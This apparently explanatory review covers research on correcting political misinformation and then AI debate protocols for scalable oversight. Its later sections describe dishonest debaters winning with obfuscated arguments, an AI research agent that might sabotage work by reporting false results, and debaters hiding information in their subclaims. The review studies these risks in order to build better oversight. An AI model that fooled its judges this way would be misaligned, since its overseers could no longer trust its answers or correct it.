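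But the sample included only 33 conservatives, so the difference depends on about five people's answers. The statement participants judged also said that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons before US forces arrived, which gave believers a ready explanation for why nobody had found any. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment the next spring with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. One possible reason is that the Bush administration had by then moved away from the weapons as its justification for the war.

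Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, including the polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely, and found that none backfired.

The same was true during a presidential campaign. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people, run in the two months before the 2020 US election. The experiments used false claims circulating at the time and PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. On a scale from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 100 (certain that it is true), seeing a false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points, and adding the fact-check lowered belief by an average of 10.5. The fact-checks significantly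 reduced belief in 20 of 24 tests and backfired in none.

Partisanship still affects how much people change their beliefs after a correction. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that people are "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicts the other side. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020), a joint paper by the two pairs of researchers, reports that responses varied with ideology on about 80% of the issues Wood and Porter had tested. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, Democrats changed their beliefs more than Republicans when a fact-check went against their own party. This may be because Republicans trusted PolitiFact less or had encountered the false claims more often beforehand.

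### Changing a belief without changing a vote

A correction can affect what people believe about the fact, how they feel about the politician who got it wrong, and whether they keep repeating the claim. A rival candidate usually cares most about how people feel about the politician, which is the hardest of the three to change.

In September 2016, Nyhan and colleagues showed each of 4,186 Americans one of several articles. One article was about birdwatching, and the others reported Donald Trump's convention speech, which portrayed crime as rising. Some versions added FBI figures showing a long fall in violent crime, and some of those also quoted Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman, questioning the figures. In one version, he also said the FBI couldn't be trusted because it hadn't recommended charges against Hillary Clinton.

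Participants then rated how far crime had risen or fallen on a five-point scale, where 5 meant a large rise. In the smaller of two samples, Trump supporters who read the speech without a correction averaged 4.17. Those who also read the FBI figures averaged 3.31, and those who read the figures followed by Manafort's denial averaged 3.62. In both samples, the denial seems to have undone about a third of the correction, but Trump supporters who read both were still closer to the truth than those who read no correction.

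The fact-check had no significant effect on how favourably they viewed Trump, however. They seem to have accepted the number it gave, but it made them rate the article as less fair and, in most comparisons, made them more doubtful about federal crime statistics.

Nyhan and colleagues repeated the test on the night of the first presidential debate, when Trump said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of the participants then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. On a five-point scale of belief that unemployment had risen, this correction lowered Trump supporters' ratings by 0.54 points and Clinton supporters' ratings by 0.34 points. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read the correction were slightly less likely than those who had not to say that he had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him.

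These two experiments could have missed a small loss of support. In the first, Trump's supporters rated him 0.10 points lower in one sample and 0.21 points lower in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Coppock and colleagues had far more data and found that fact-checks changed feelings about politicians and political groups by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. Le Pen's supporters in France also learned the official figures on immigration without turning against her.

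All these politicians were famous, and most voters had already made up their minds about them. Nyhan and colleagues expect corrections to matter more when the candidates are less familiar and party loyalty is weaker. They also tested only one correction at a time, and a long series of exposed falsehoods might hurt a candidate more. A fact-check may also help a candidate who told the truth. Coppock and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wintersieck in which people thought better of a candidate's debate performance after a fact-check confirmed the candidate's statements.

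There is less evidence about whether corrections stop people from sharing a claim. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work finding that Facebook's warning labels reduced both people's belief in false stories and their intention to share them. What people intend to share may differ from what they actually share, and someone may share a story they doubt because it is funny or hurts an opponent.

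### Does it matter who makes the correction?

A correction should be more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks a damaging rumour about a Democratic policy has a 50% chance of being true. If the voter expects a Democratic politician to deny the rumour for certain when it is false and 80% of the time when it is true, a denial should lower the voter's estimate only to 44%. A Republican would have less reason to deny it. If the voter expects a Republican to deny the rumour 30% of the time when it is false but only 3% of the time when it is true, a Republican's denial should lower the estimate from 50% to 9%.

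Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested this with a real rumour. In 2009 Sarah Palin and other Republicans claimed that President Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care. In May 2010, Berinsky asked about 1,600 Americans whether the new law required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss options including euthanasia. Most had first read one of four news stories:

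- the rumour alone
- the rumour with a correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older people
- the rumour with that correction and a quotation from a Democrat who had helped to draft the provision
- the rumour with that correction and a quotation from a Republican who had helped to draft it

Among people who read no story, 50% rejected the rumour. Reading the rumour alone lowered this by about 5 points, and adding any of the three corrections raised it by about 10 points compared with the rumour alone. The Republican correction had the highest rejection rate, at 58%, but the three corrections did not differ significantly.

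Berinsky then looked only at the 876 people who had passed two attention tests, since careless readers might not notice who was speaking. In this group the Republican correction had a larger lead, and it worked best on both Democrats and Republicans. But its lead was not statistically significant over the Democratic correction (p = 0.147) and only marginally significant over the non-partisan one (p = 0.068). The experiment clearly shows that corrections worked. It is often cited as proof that unlikely sources persuade best, but it leaves some doubt about how much the Republican source added.

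The Democrat's quotation may even have reduced support for the reform. Among the attentive readers, those who saw it were significantly less likely to favour the reform than those who saw the Republican's. If that result is reliable, politicians who defend their own policy can persuade people that a rumour is false and still reduce their support for the policy.

*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) found stronger support for the idea. Its survey experiment tested how well different partisan sources corrected misperceptions about the scientific consensus on climate change. Republicans who spoke against their party's usual position were the most persuasive, regardless of the listener's party. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports that they were also more effective than scientists.

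Such Republicans may persuade people partly because they are rare, and they are rare partly because speaking out can hurt them politically. Benegal and Scruggs cite Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who called for action on climate change and lost his primary in 2010. As with the silence about Biden's victory, politicians may be least willing to make the most persuasive corrections.

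Other studies have found that the source matters little. In 2006 Nyhan and Reifler attributed their articles to either the New York Times or Fox News, and detected no difference in how well the corrections worked. In a 2017 experiment described by Lee and colleagues, Swire and others attributed corrections of Trump's claims to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website. The source made a significant difference only to Republicans who didn't support Trump, who responded most to corrections from other Republicans.

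Lee and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to testing whether people accept a correction from the other side. In April 2024, they showed 110 liberals and 106 conservatives six true and six false headlines formatted as Facebook posts. For some participants, the false posts carried warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker". These participants first read either that the Blue one leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false, or that the Red one did the reverse.

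Warnings from either side's fact-checker led both conservatives and liberals to rate false stories that favoured their own side as less accurate. On a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate), conservatives rated these stories 4.71 on average without a warning, 2.87 with a warning from the Red Fact-Checker and 3.19 with one from the Blue. Liberals' average ratings were 3.77 without a warning, 2.37 with a Red warning and 2.46 with a Blue one. For both groups together, whether the fact-checker shared their politics made no significant difference.

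Fact-checkers may have been more persuasive in one case when they rejected stories that favoured their own side. Conservatives already doubted false stories that favoured liberals, but they doubted them significantly more when the Blue Fact-Checker also called them false. Lee and colleagues found no similar effect among liberals.

This is encouraging for rivals, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The fact-checkers were fictional, their warnings appeared only on false stories, and participants gave their ratings immediately. A professional fact-checker who explains a warning may also persuade people who would ignore a politician saying the same thing. These studies suggest that receiving a correction matters more than who delivers it. Corrections from an unlikely source sometimes work better, but that advantage is usually smaller and less reliable than the effect of the correction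 itself.

### The cost of correcting one side more often

People judge a source by its record as well as by each correction. In *Truth-Seeking vs. Balance*, Shin (2026) examined what happens when journalists correct one party more than the other. US journalists have corrected Republicans more often, while much of the public thinks misinformation comes from both parties or mainly from Democrats.

Shin ran two experiments in which people judged news sources by their corrections on a range of topics. The effect of an uneven record depended on whom people blamed for misinformation:

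- People who blamed both parties found a source less credible when it mostly corrected one side, even if the imbalance favoured their own party.
- People who blamed the opposing party found a source that mostly corrected that party as credible as a balanced one. They found a source that mostly corrected their own party less credible.

People who blame both parties are the hardest for a fact-checker to please, because criticism of one party doesn't win them over. A checker who holds both parties to the same standard can still correct one more often than the other, and so lose credibility with these people. The checker could keep their trust by correcting both parties equally often, but would then give a misleading picture of which party is less accurate.

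This can be consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that warnings worked even when participants knew that the fact-checker was biased, because Lee and colleagues measured belief in particular stories, whereas Shin measured the credibility of the source. The two can move in opposite directions, as when Trump's supporters accepted the crime figures but rated the article as less fair. A one-sided source may therefore correct people's beliefs each time while losing the audience it needs for later corrections.

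A political party corrects only its opponents, so its record of corrections is entirely one-sided. Shin studied news sources, though, and voters may not hold one-sidedness against a party, since they don't expect it to be neutral. But a party also starts with less credibility to lose than a news source does.

### What a refuted accusation leaves behind

Corrections can also fail when people accept that an accusation was false but still think less of the person accused. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) measured it in two experiments with 954 Americans.

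Participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. For some candidates, the first post made an accusation of misconduct and the second refuted it with facts. For others, both posts were harmless. If the refutations had worked completely, participants would have rated the two groups of candidates equally.

Instead, participants rated the falsely accused candidates lower. The average gap was 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. It shrank to 0.27 within half an hour, and was still 0.27 when Cohen and colleagues measured it again two days later in the second experiment. If the differences between participants follow a bell curve, about 70% of them rated the falsely accused candidates lower at first, and about 60% still did so after two days. The figure would be 50% if the false accusations had done no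 lasting harm.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the gap, which remained even when participants correctly remembered both the accusation and the refutation. People who relied more on intuition, knew less about digital media or were younger showed a larger effect immediately after reading the posts, but political orientation made no difference.

Some earlier studies of people outside politics found that a retraction removed all the damage, so whether damage persists may depend on the setting. Where it does, rivals have a reason to make false accusations. A candidate whose accusation is refuted can still gain an advantage if the accusation hurts the target more than the refutation hurts the accuser.

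### Making a rebuttal stick

A refutation may work better if it also explains what really happened. In a classic experiment, people read that a warehouse had caught fire and that it contained badly stored flammable chemicals. They later learned that there had been no chemicals, but many still blamed the chemicals for the fire. People blamed the chemicals less when they also learned that arson was the cause.

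Nyhan and Reifler applied this to politics in *Displacing misinformation about events*, an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Everyone read that a fictional state senator, Don Swensen, had resigned. A second version of the story also suggested that he was leaving because of a bribery investigation. In a third version, Swensen denied this and produced a letter from prosecutors saying he was not under investigation. A fourth added that he was about to become president of a university and had been unable to announce it earlier.

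| What people read about the resignation | Change in favourability (six-point scale) | Change in belief that he broke the law (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion of bribery | −0.58 | +0.78 |
| Suggestion and denial with letter | −0.39 | +0.55 |
| Suggestion, denial and another explanation | +0.08 | +0.06 |

The changes are relative to people who read only that Swensen had resigned. The denial repaired less than a third of the damage, even though it came with strong evidence, while the alternative explanation repaired nearly all of it. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that some of the gain in favourability may have come from the prestige of the new job, but this would not easily explain why people also became less likely to think he had broken the law. The experiment didn't mention Swensen's party, so it can't show whether hostile partisans would accept the explanation.

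Another approach is to tie the reply to the original message, so that people who see the message again will remember the reply. In *Poison Parasite Counter*, Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and Rogers showed people an advertisement for a fictional candidate, Walter McKinley, who boasted of creating jobs. Some later saw a reply printed over a copy of McKinley's advertisement, while others saw an ordinary reply with a different design.

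In one experiment, the two replies worked equally well at first. About ten minutes later, after participants saw McKinley's advertisement again, those who had seen the reply on the copy rated their likelihood of voting for him 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale than those who had seen the ordinary reply. In another experiment, 330 people answered questions over 16 days. Between the sixth day and the last, the reply on the copy still reduced McKinley's support by an average of 0.72 points compared with an unrelated advertisement. The ordinary reply's effect was by then too small to be statistically significant.

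Unlike the fact-checks of Trump, these replies reduced support, probably because participants knew nothing else about McKinley and had no party loyalty to him. But the technique doesn't require the reply to be true, so a dishonest rival could use it to make a false accusation last longer.

### How large the effects are, and how long they last

Researchers mostly agree that corrections reduce false beliefs on average, but not on how long the effect lasts. When Coppock and colleagues questioned people again at least a week later, about 66% of the original effect remained. In the two experiments with a third round of questions, 50% remained after more than two weeks. Coppock and colleagues also cite two studies by Porter and Wood, one conducted in three countries and the other in ten countries, in which about 40% of the effect remained after two weeks.

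However, Carey and colleagues reported in 2022 that corrections about COVID-19 had no lasting effect in the United States or Britain, although they tested fewer claims. In Berinsky's first experiment, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after about a week. But Berinsky counted only people who firmly rejected the rumour, and many had become unsure again. A finer scale might have recorded this as a smaller change.

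The falsehood may also outlast the correction. In both of Berinsky's experiments, the beliefs of people who had read only the rumour held steady, while the corrections lost much of their effect. Coppock and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison because they considered it unethical to send people away misinformed, so they showed everyone the relevant fact-checks first.

Berinsky suggested that repeating a rumour, even to debunk it, makes it more familiar and so easier to believe. A second experiment, in October 2010, tested this by asking some people extra questions that repeated the rumour. The repetition appeared to strengthen belief in the rumour among people who had read it without a correction, though the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). It had no detectable effect on people who had also read a correction. That fits the later finding by Ecker and colleagues that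 repeating a falsehood to correct it does little harm.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments that showed people the correction. Outside experiments, partisans can avoid a correction or never come across it. Coppock and colleagues chose popular fact-checks, and those of claims that suited Republicans averaged about 139,000 page views in eight weeks, in a year when more than 150 million Americans voted. We also can't tell from page views how many of the readers had believed the claims.

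## What do AI debate protocols guarantee?

The designers of an AI debate have more control than people who correct a politician, who can't choose their audience or make the politician answer. The designers can set all the rules, including what each side must state, who picks the next point of dispute and what the judge has to decide. Computer scientists have proved that some sets of rules, which they call protocols, favour the truth, provided that the question, the debaters and the judge meet certain conditions.

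### Checking one number out of 1,024

Suppose a company's accounts list 1,024 payments, and an AI debater, Alice, claims that they add up to $500,000. The judge has time to look at only one payment. Alice must give totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512, and the judge checks that these add up to $500,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. The other debater, Bob, picks the half he says is wrong, and Alice must split that half the same way. The disputed total covers 512 payments after one round, 256 after two, and a single payment after ten. The judge looks up that payment, and Alice wins if she stated its amount correctly.

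If Alice lied about the total, Bob can trace the error to a payment she misstated. If she told the truth, she can give true totals at every step, so Bob has no false figure to pick. Either way, the judge does ten additions and looks up one number. A million payments would take only twenty rounds.

Irving and colleagues used this method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. They also proved that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE.

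- **Polynomial time** means that the number of steps the judge needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.
- **PSPACE** is the set of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than that, however long it takes.
- **Optimal play** means that each debater always makes the best possible move, however much computation it takes to find.

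One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, which two perfect debaters can settle by playing the game. A judge who hears one argument and no reply can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies the evidence. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

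Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" because they didn't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and debate can fail without it.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could win the dispute about payments because he could add them up himself and see which half was wrong. But a debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong.

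*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors takes vastly more computation. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She takes the range where the smaller factor would have to be, splits it in half, and claims that neither half contains a factor. Both she and her opponent, Bob, know that one of the halves does contain a factor, but neither knows which. If Bob guesses which half to challenge at every split, the chance that he has picked the correct half every time after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

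This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument with many steps, whose error neither the honest debater nor the judge can find. The judge can't just side with Bob when he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long and correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps nearly all check out. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 at random will find it only 2% of the time.

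Barnes and Christiano didn't expect factoring to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. Their experiments with people debating physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument on every question they studied. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses that claim to argue for the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has a large stock of plausible falsehoods to argue from.

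To expose a falsehood in a debate, the rival must therefore know that it is false and also find a part of it that the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would reveal its errors, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would hold unless the argument contained many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

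### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) responded by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and may object to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob no longer has to guess which branch contains the error, because he can see every step.

One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice searches for studies, discards those with clear flaws and analyses the rest, giving her reasons for each step. People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice estimates what share of people would call it flawed, such as three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to her estimate.

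Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If everyone would judge each step the same way, the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument. If opinions vary, the number depends on how much small shifts in opinion could change the final answer. In that case, the honest debater has at least a 60% chance of winning, and the judge can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

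The protocol requires a complete argument that people could check in full if they had the time. Powerful AI systems may reach correct answers that no argument of manageable length can establish. Barnes and Christiano had noticed a similar problem with human experts, who are often justifiably 90% sure of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. The protocol also requires debaters who can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

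### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Writing everything out is often impractical even when possible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a programmer would have to document how and why every part of a large program works. Their protocol goes back to splitting claims into parts, but Bob no longer has to say which part is false.

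Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. She gains if Bob's new estimates imply that his old one was off in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes rise with each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can more than recover her earlier losses.

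Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can call each of them 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so she can't beat Bob's odds even though he can't find the flaw.

But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, he can still call each 90% likely and insist that one is false. He is then only slightly wrong about each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion.

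An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims only slightly affect the conclusion. Suppose she claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A 5% doubt about each study can then create at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion, which is a fourfold increase. In the argument that needs all ten subclaims, doubt can grow tenfold.

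Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under this protocol, Alice can secure a positive reward against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. They also proved that if she often lies, some Bob with moderately more computation can hold her average reward below what she would have earned by being honest, even if her arguments are unstable. Training that reached the protocol's equilibrium would teach Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly.

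This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with some lies. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then adapts to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Their proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him as the proof does requires knowing the right answers in advance. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who joined as coauthors found and fixed the error.

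Researchers disagree about whether the protocol solves the original problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She had wanted a way to tell long, correct arguments from obfuscated ones, but this protocol rejects both if they are unstable. Rejecting both is safe but gives up some true answers. Mathematical proofs are an obvious case, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check proofs instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments.

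In the same discussion, Irving said that the protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might be able to follow arguments that Bob couldn't.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea of stability in a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

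Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some topic support an assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If her claim is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so Bob will catch her about a quarter of the time by checking one at random. If she lists only 50, misreporting one could be enough to make a false claim look true. Bob might then catch her only one time in 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

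These chances multiply when the subclaims have subclaims of their own. With three levels, each like the first example, a single debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, and 300 debates catch it about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging nearly a million subclaims.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Alice and Bob also both do best by following the rules, whatever the other does. This should make training easier than when Bob has to keep adapting to Alice.

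They also proved that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without examining how they reach them. In the example, Bob and the judge would always need to examine on the order of 64 final subclaims between them, even if Bob were perfectly honest. This supports what Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020. Random checking works for robust arguments, and where it fails, cleverer black-box protocols won't help much.

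Bob needs little skill in this protocol, and he doesn't need to be a rival. He only has to understand how the argument fits together and pick at random, which a neutral auditor could do just as well. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents a method that needs no second AI. According to Li and colleagues, the method works if the answer would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure. It also requires the whole computation to be fixed at the start. A judge with the right checks can therefore sometimes learn the truth from a single AI, just as a sufficiently sceptical buyer can learn it from a single seller.

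### A judge who is right by definition

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that these proofs treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. If people consistently accept a certain kind of falsehood, the protocols will reward it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allowed for opinions that vary at random, but left open what happens when people reliably get some questions wrong. When another reader of the 2025 summary asked about systematically biased judges, Irving gave safety research as a worrying example, because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to supervise AI systems that do this research, and people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

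Even if the judge made only occasional random mistakes, wrongly rejecting 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 300 debates about 95% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but would then need many more debates to catch a lying Alice, who may lose as few as one in 64. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they modelled a person checking a single AI's claims. Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

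### Training real models

The theorems describe ideal play, which training may not achieve. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, and rewarded the prover for exposing inaccurate ones and for reaching correct answers.

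Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate between two 3-billion-parameter models, its estimates all stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims became less relevant to the claims they were meant to support, so its arguments weren't stable. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed it from the original model. The larger models' verdicts were noisy too, so the rewards didn't reliably reflect correctness. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better, and 120 rounds of training took four days.

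Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, and argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation. Their experiment can't settle this, because the prover barely changed in response to its incentives and so couldn't show where they lead. The models were also far weaker than those developers need help supervising. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they accept that their results don't refute the protocol. But the results do show that a model won't necessarily learn to play well just because honest play provably wins.

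### Where a safety case needs debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their case rests on four claims:

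1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays honest while the company uses it.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. The first depends on training, which can fail, as it did for Guan and Hou. Training must also explore widely enough, because an agent that never tries the honest strategy can't learn that this strategy wins. For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent after deployment, since its tasks may change.

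The fourth claim is necessary because even a guarantee that holds still allows some wrong answers. An agent that is honest 99.9% of the time will give about ten dishonest answers in 10,000. That error rate may be acceptable if the harm from bad research builds up slowly, but not if a single answer could cause a disaster.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they choose, which none of these protocols is designed to prevent. Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

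*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases for alignment to justify deploying systems they have already built, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to help reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection has less force against a safety case based on debate, because such a case specifies how to train the agent before deployment and includes further training during use.

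## Does debate make judges of AI answers more accurate?

Training models to debate is slow and can fail, but researchers can test part of the idea without any training. They have existing AI models debate questions with known answers, then count how often a judge reaches the right verdict. In training, that verdict would determine the debaters' reward, so debate is unlikely to teach models honesty if it doesn't make judges more accurate.

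The first such experiments used questions about long reading passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer them. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 had more success when the debaters could read a passage the judge couldn't see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judging Khan and colleagues' debates were right up to 88% of the time.

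However, when the judge can't see the text being debated, a debater can win just by quoting the right sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Someone supervising an advanced AI system may be able to see a complete computer program but not know what is wrong with it. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these questions, and judges weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

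### What debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. Researchers compare it with the judge's accuracy when working alone, the judge's belief before the debate, or accuracy after consultancy. Debate can appear to help against one baseline and hurt against another.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave pairs of strong models difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one was right, and used much weaker models as judges.

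| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After hearing each adviser separately | 57.0% |
| After the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Judges were more than twice as accurate with debate as they were alone. But the debate also narrowed their options to two, one of which was right, so guessing at random between them would have given 50% accuracy. The judges apparently learned which two answers to consider, but very little about which one was right. They did better when the same advisers argued separately, without replying to each other.

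The cooperative method did best on average, but it left the judge little to decide. The advisers looked for the point on which their disagreement depended and could adopt each other's answer. They ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. A judge who always followed the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a real judge might not know which model was better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, which a supervisor worried about deception can't do.

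Comparing debate with consultancy can also exaggerate the benefit of debate. The consultant is usually made to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right only half the time. Judges can then be more accurate with debate because the consultant misled them, even if they would have done just as well alone as with debate. Elasky and colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which the consultant defends its own answer.

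### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out the rule behind a set of grids. A proposer answered each one, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker judge, given the whole problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was correct.

Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and incorrect ones. A judge that approves every answer scores badly, even if most answers are correct.

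Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judge. The gains were 14.0 points for Qwen3.5 models on the programming problems, and 14.0 points for Gemini models and 15.7 points for Claude Opus models on the puzzles. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the Qwen gain to 7.3 points. In the other two pairings, the changes were 1.4 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and −0.2 points for a smaller pair of Qwen models. Neither change was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

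Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers, while their rate of rejecting correct answers stayed roughly the same. This is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for these gains:

- **The critic must classify answers better than the judge.** On the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones as a judge who saw only the answer.
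- **The judge must check the criticism.** Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. On the three successful pairings, judges did so at least 91% of the time in full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%.

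The judges that stopped checking tended to summarise what the critic had said. Buyers in Penczynski and colleagues' experiment similarly became less careful when sellers had rivals.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. The unsuccessful pairings also used less capable models, which may explain both failures. With only five pairings, the results suggest a rule but don't establish it.

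Replies after the critic's first statement added little. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, judges on the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This fits poorly with the original theory of debate, in which a series of claims and replies leads to a point the judge can assess. However, a judge can often test a criticism of a program directly, for example by working through the input that supposedly breaks it. Longer exchanges may matter more when the judge can't do that.

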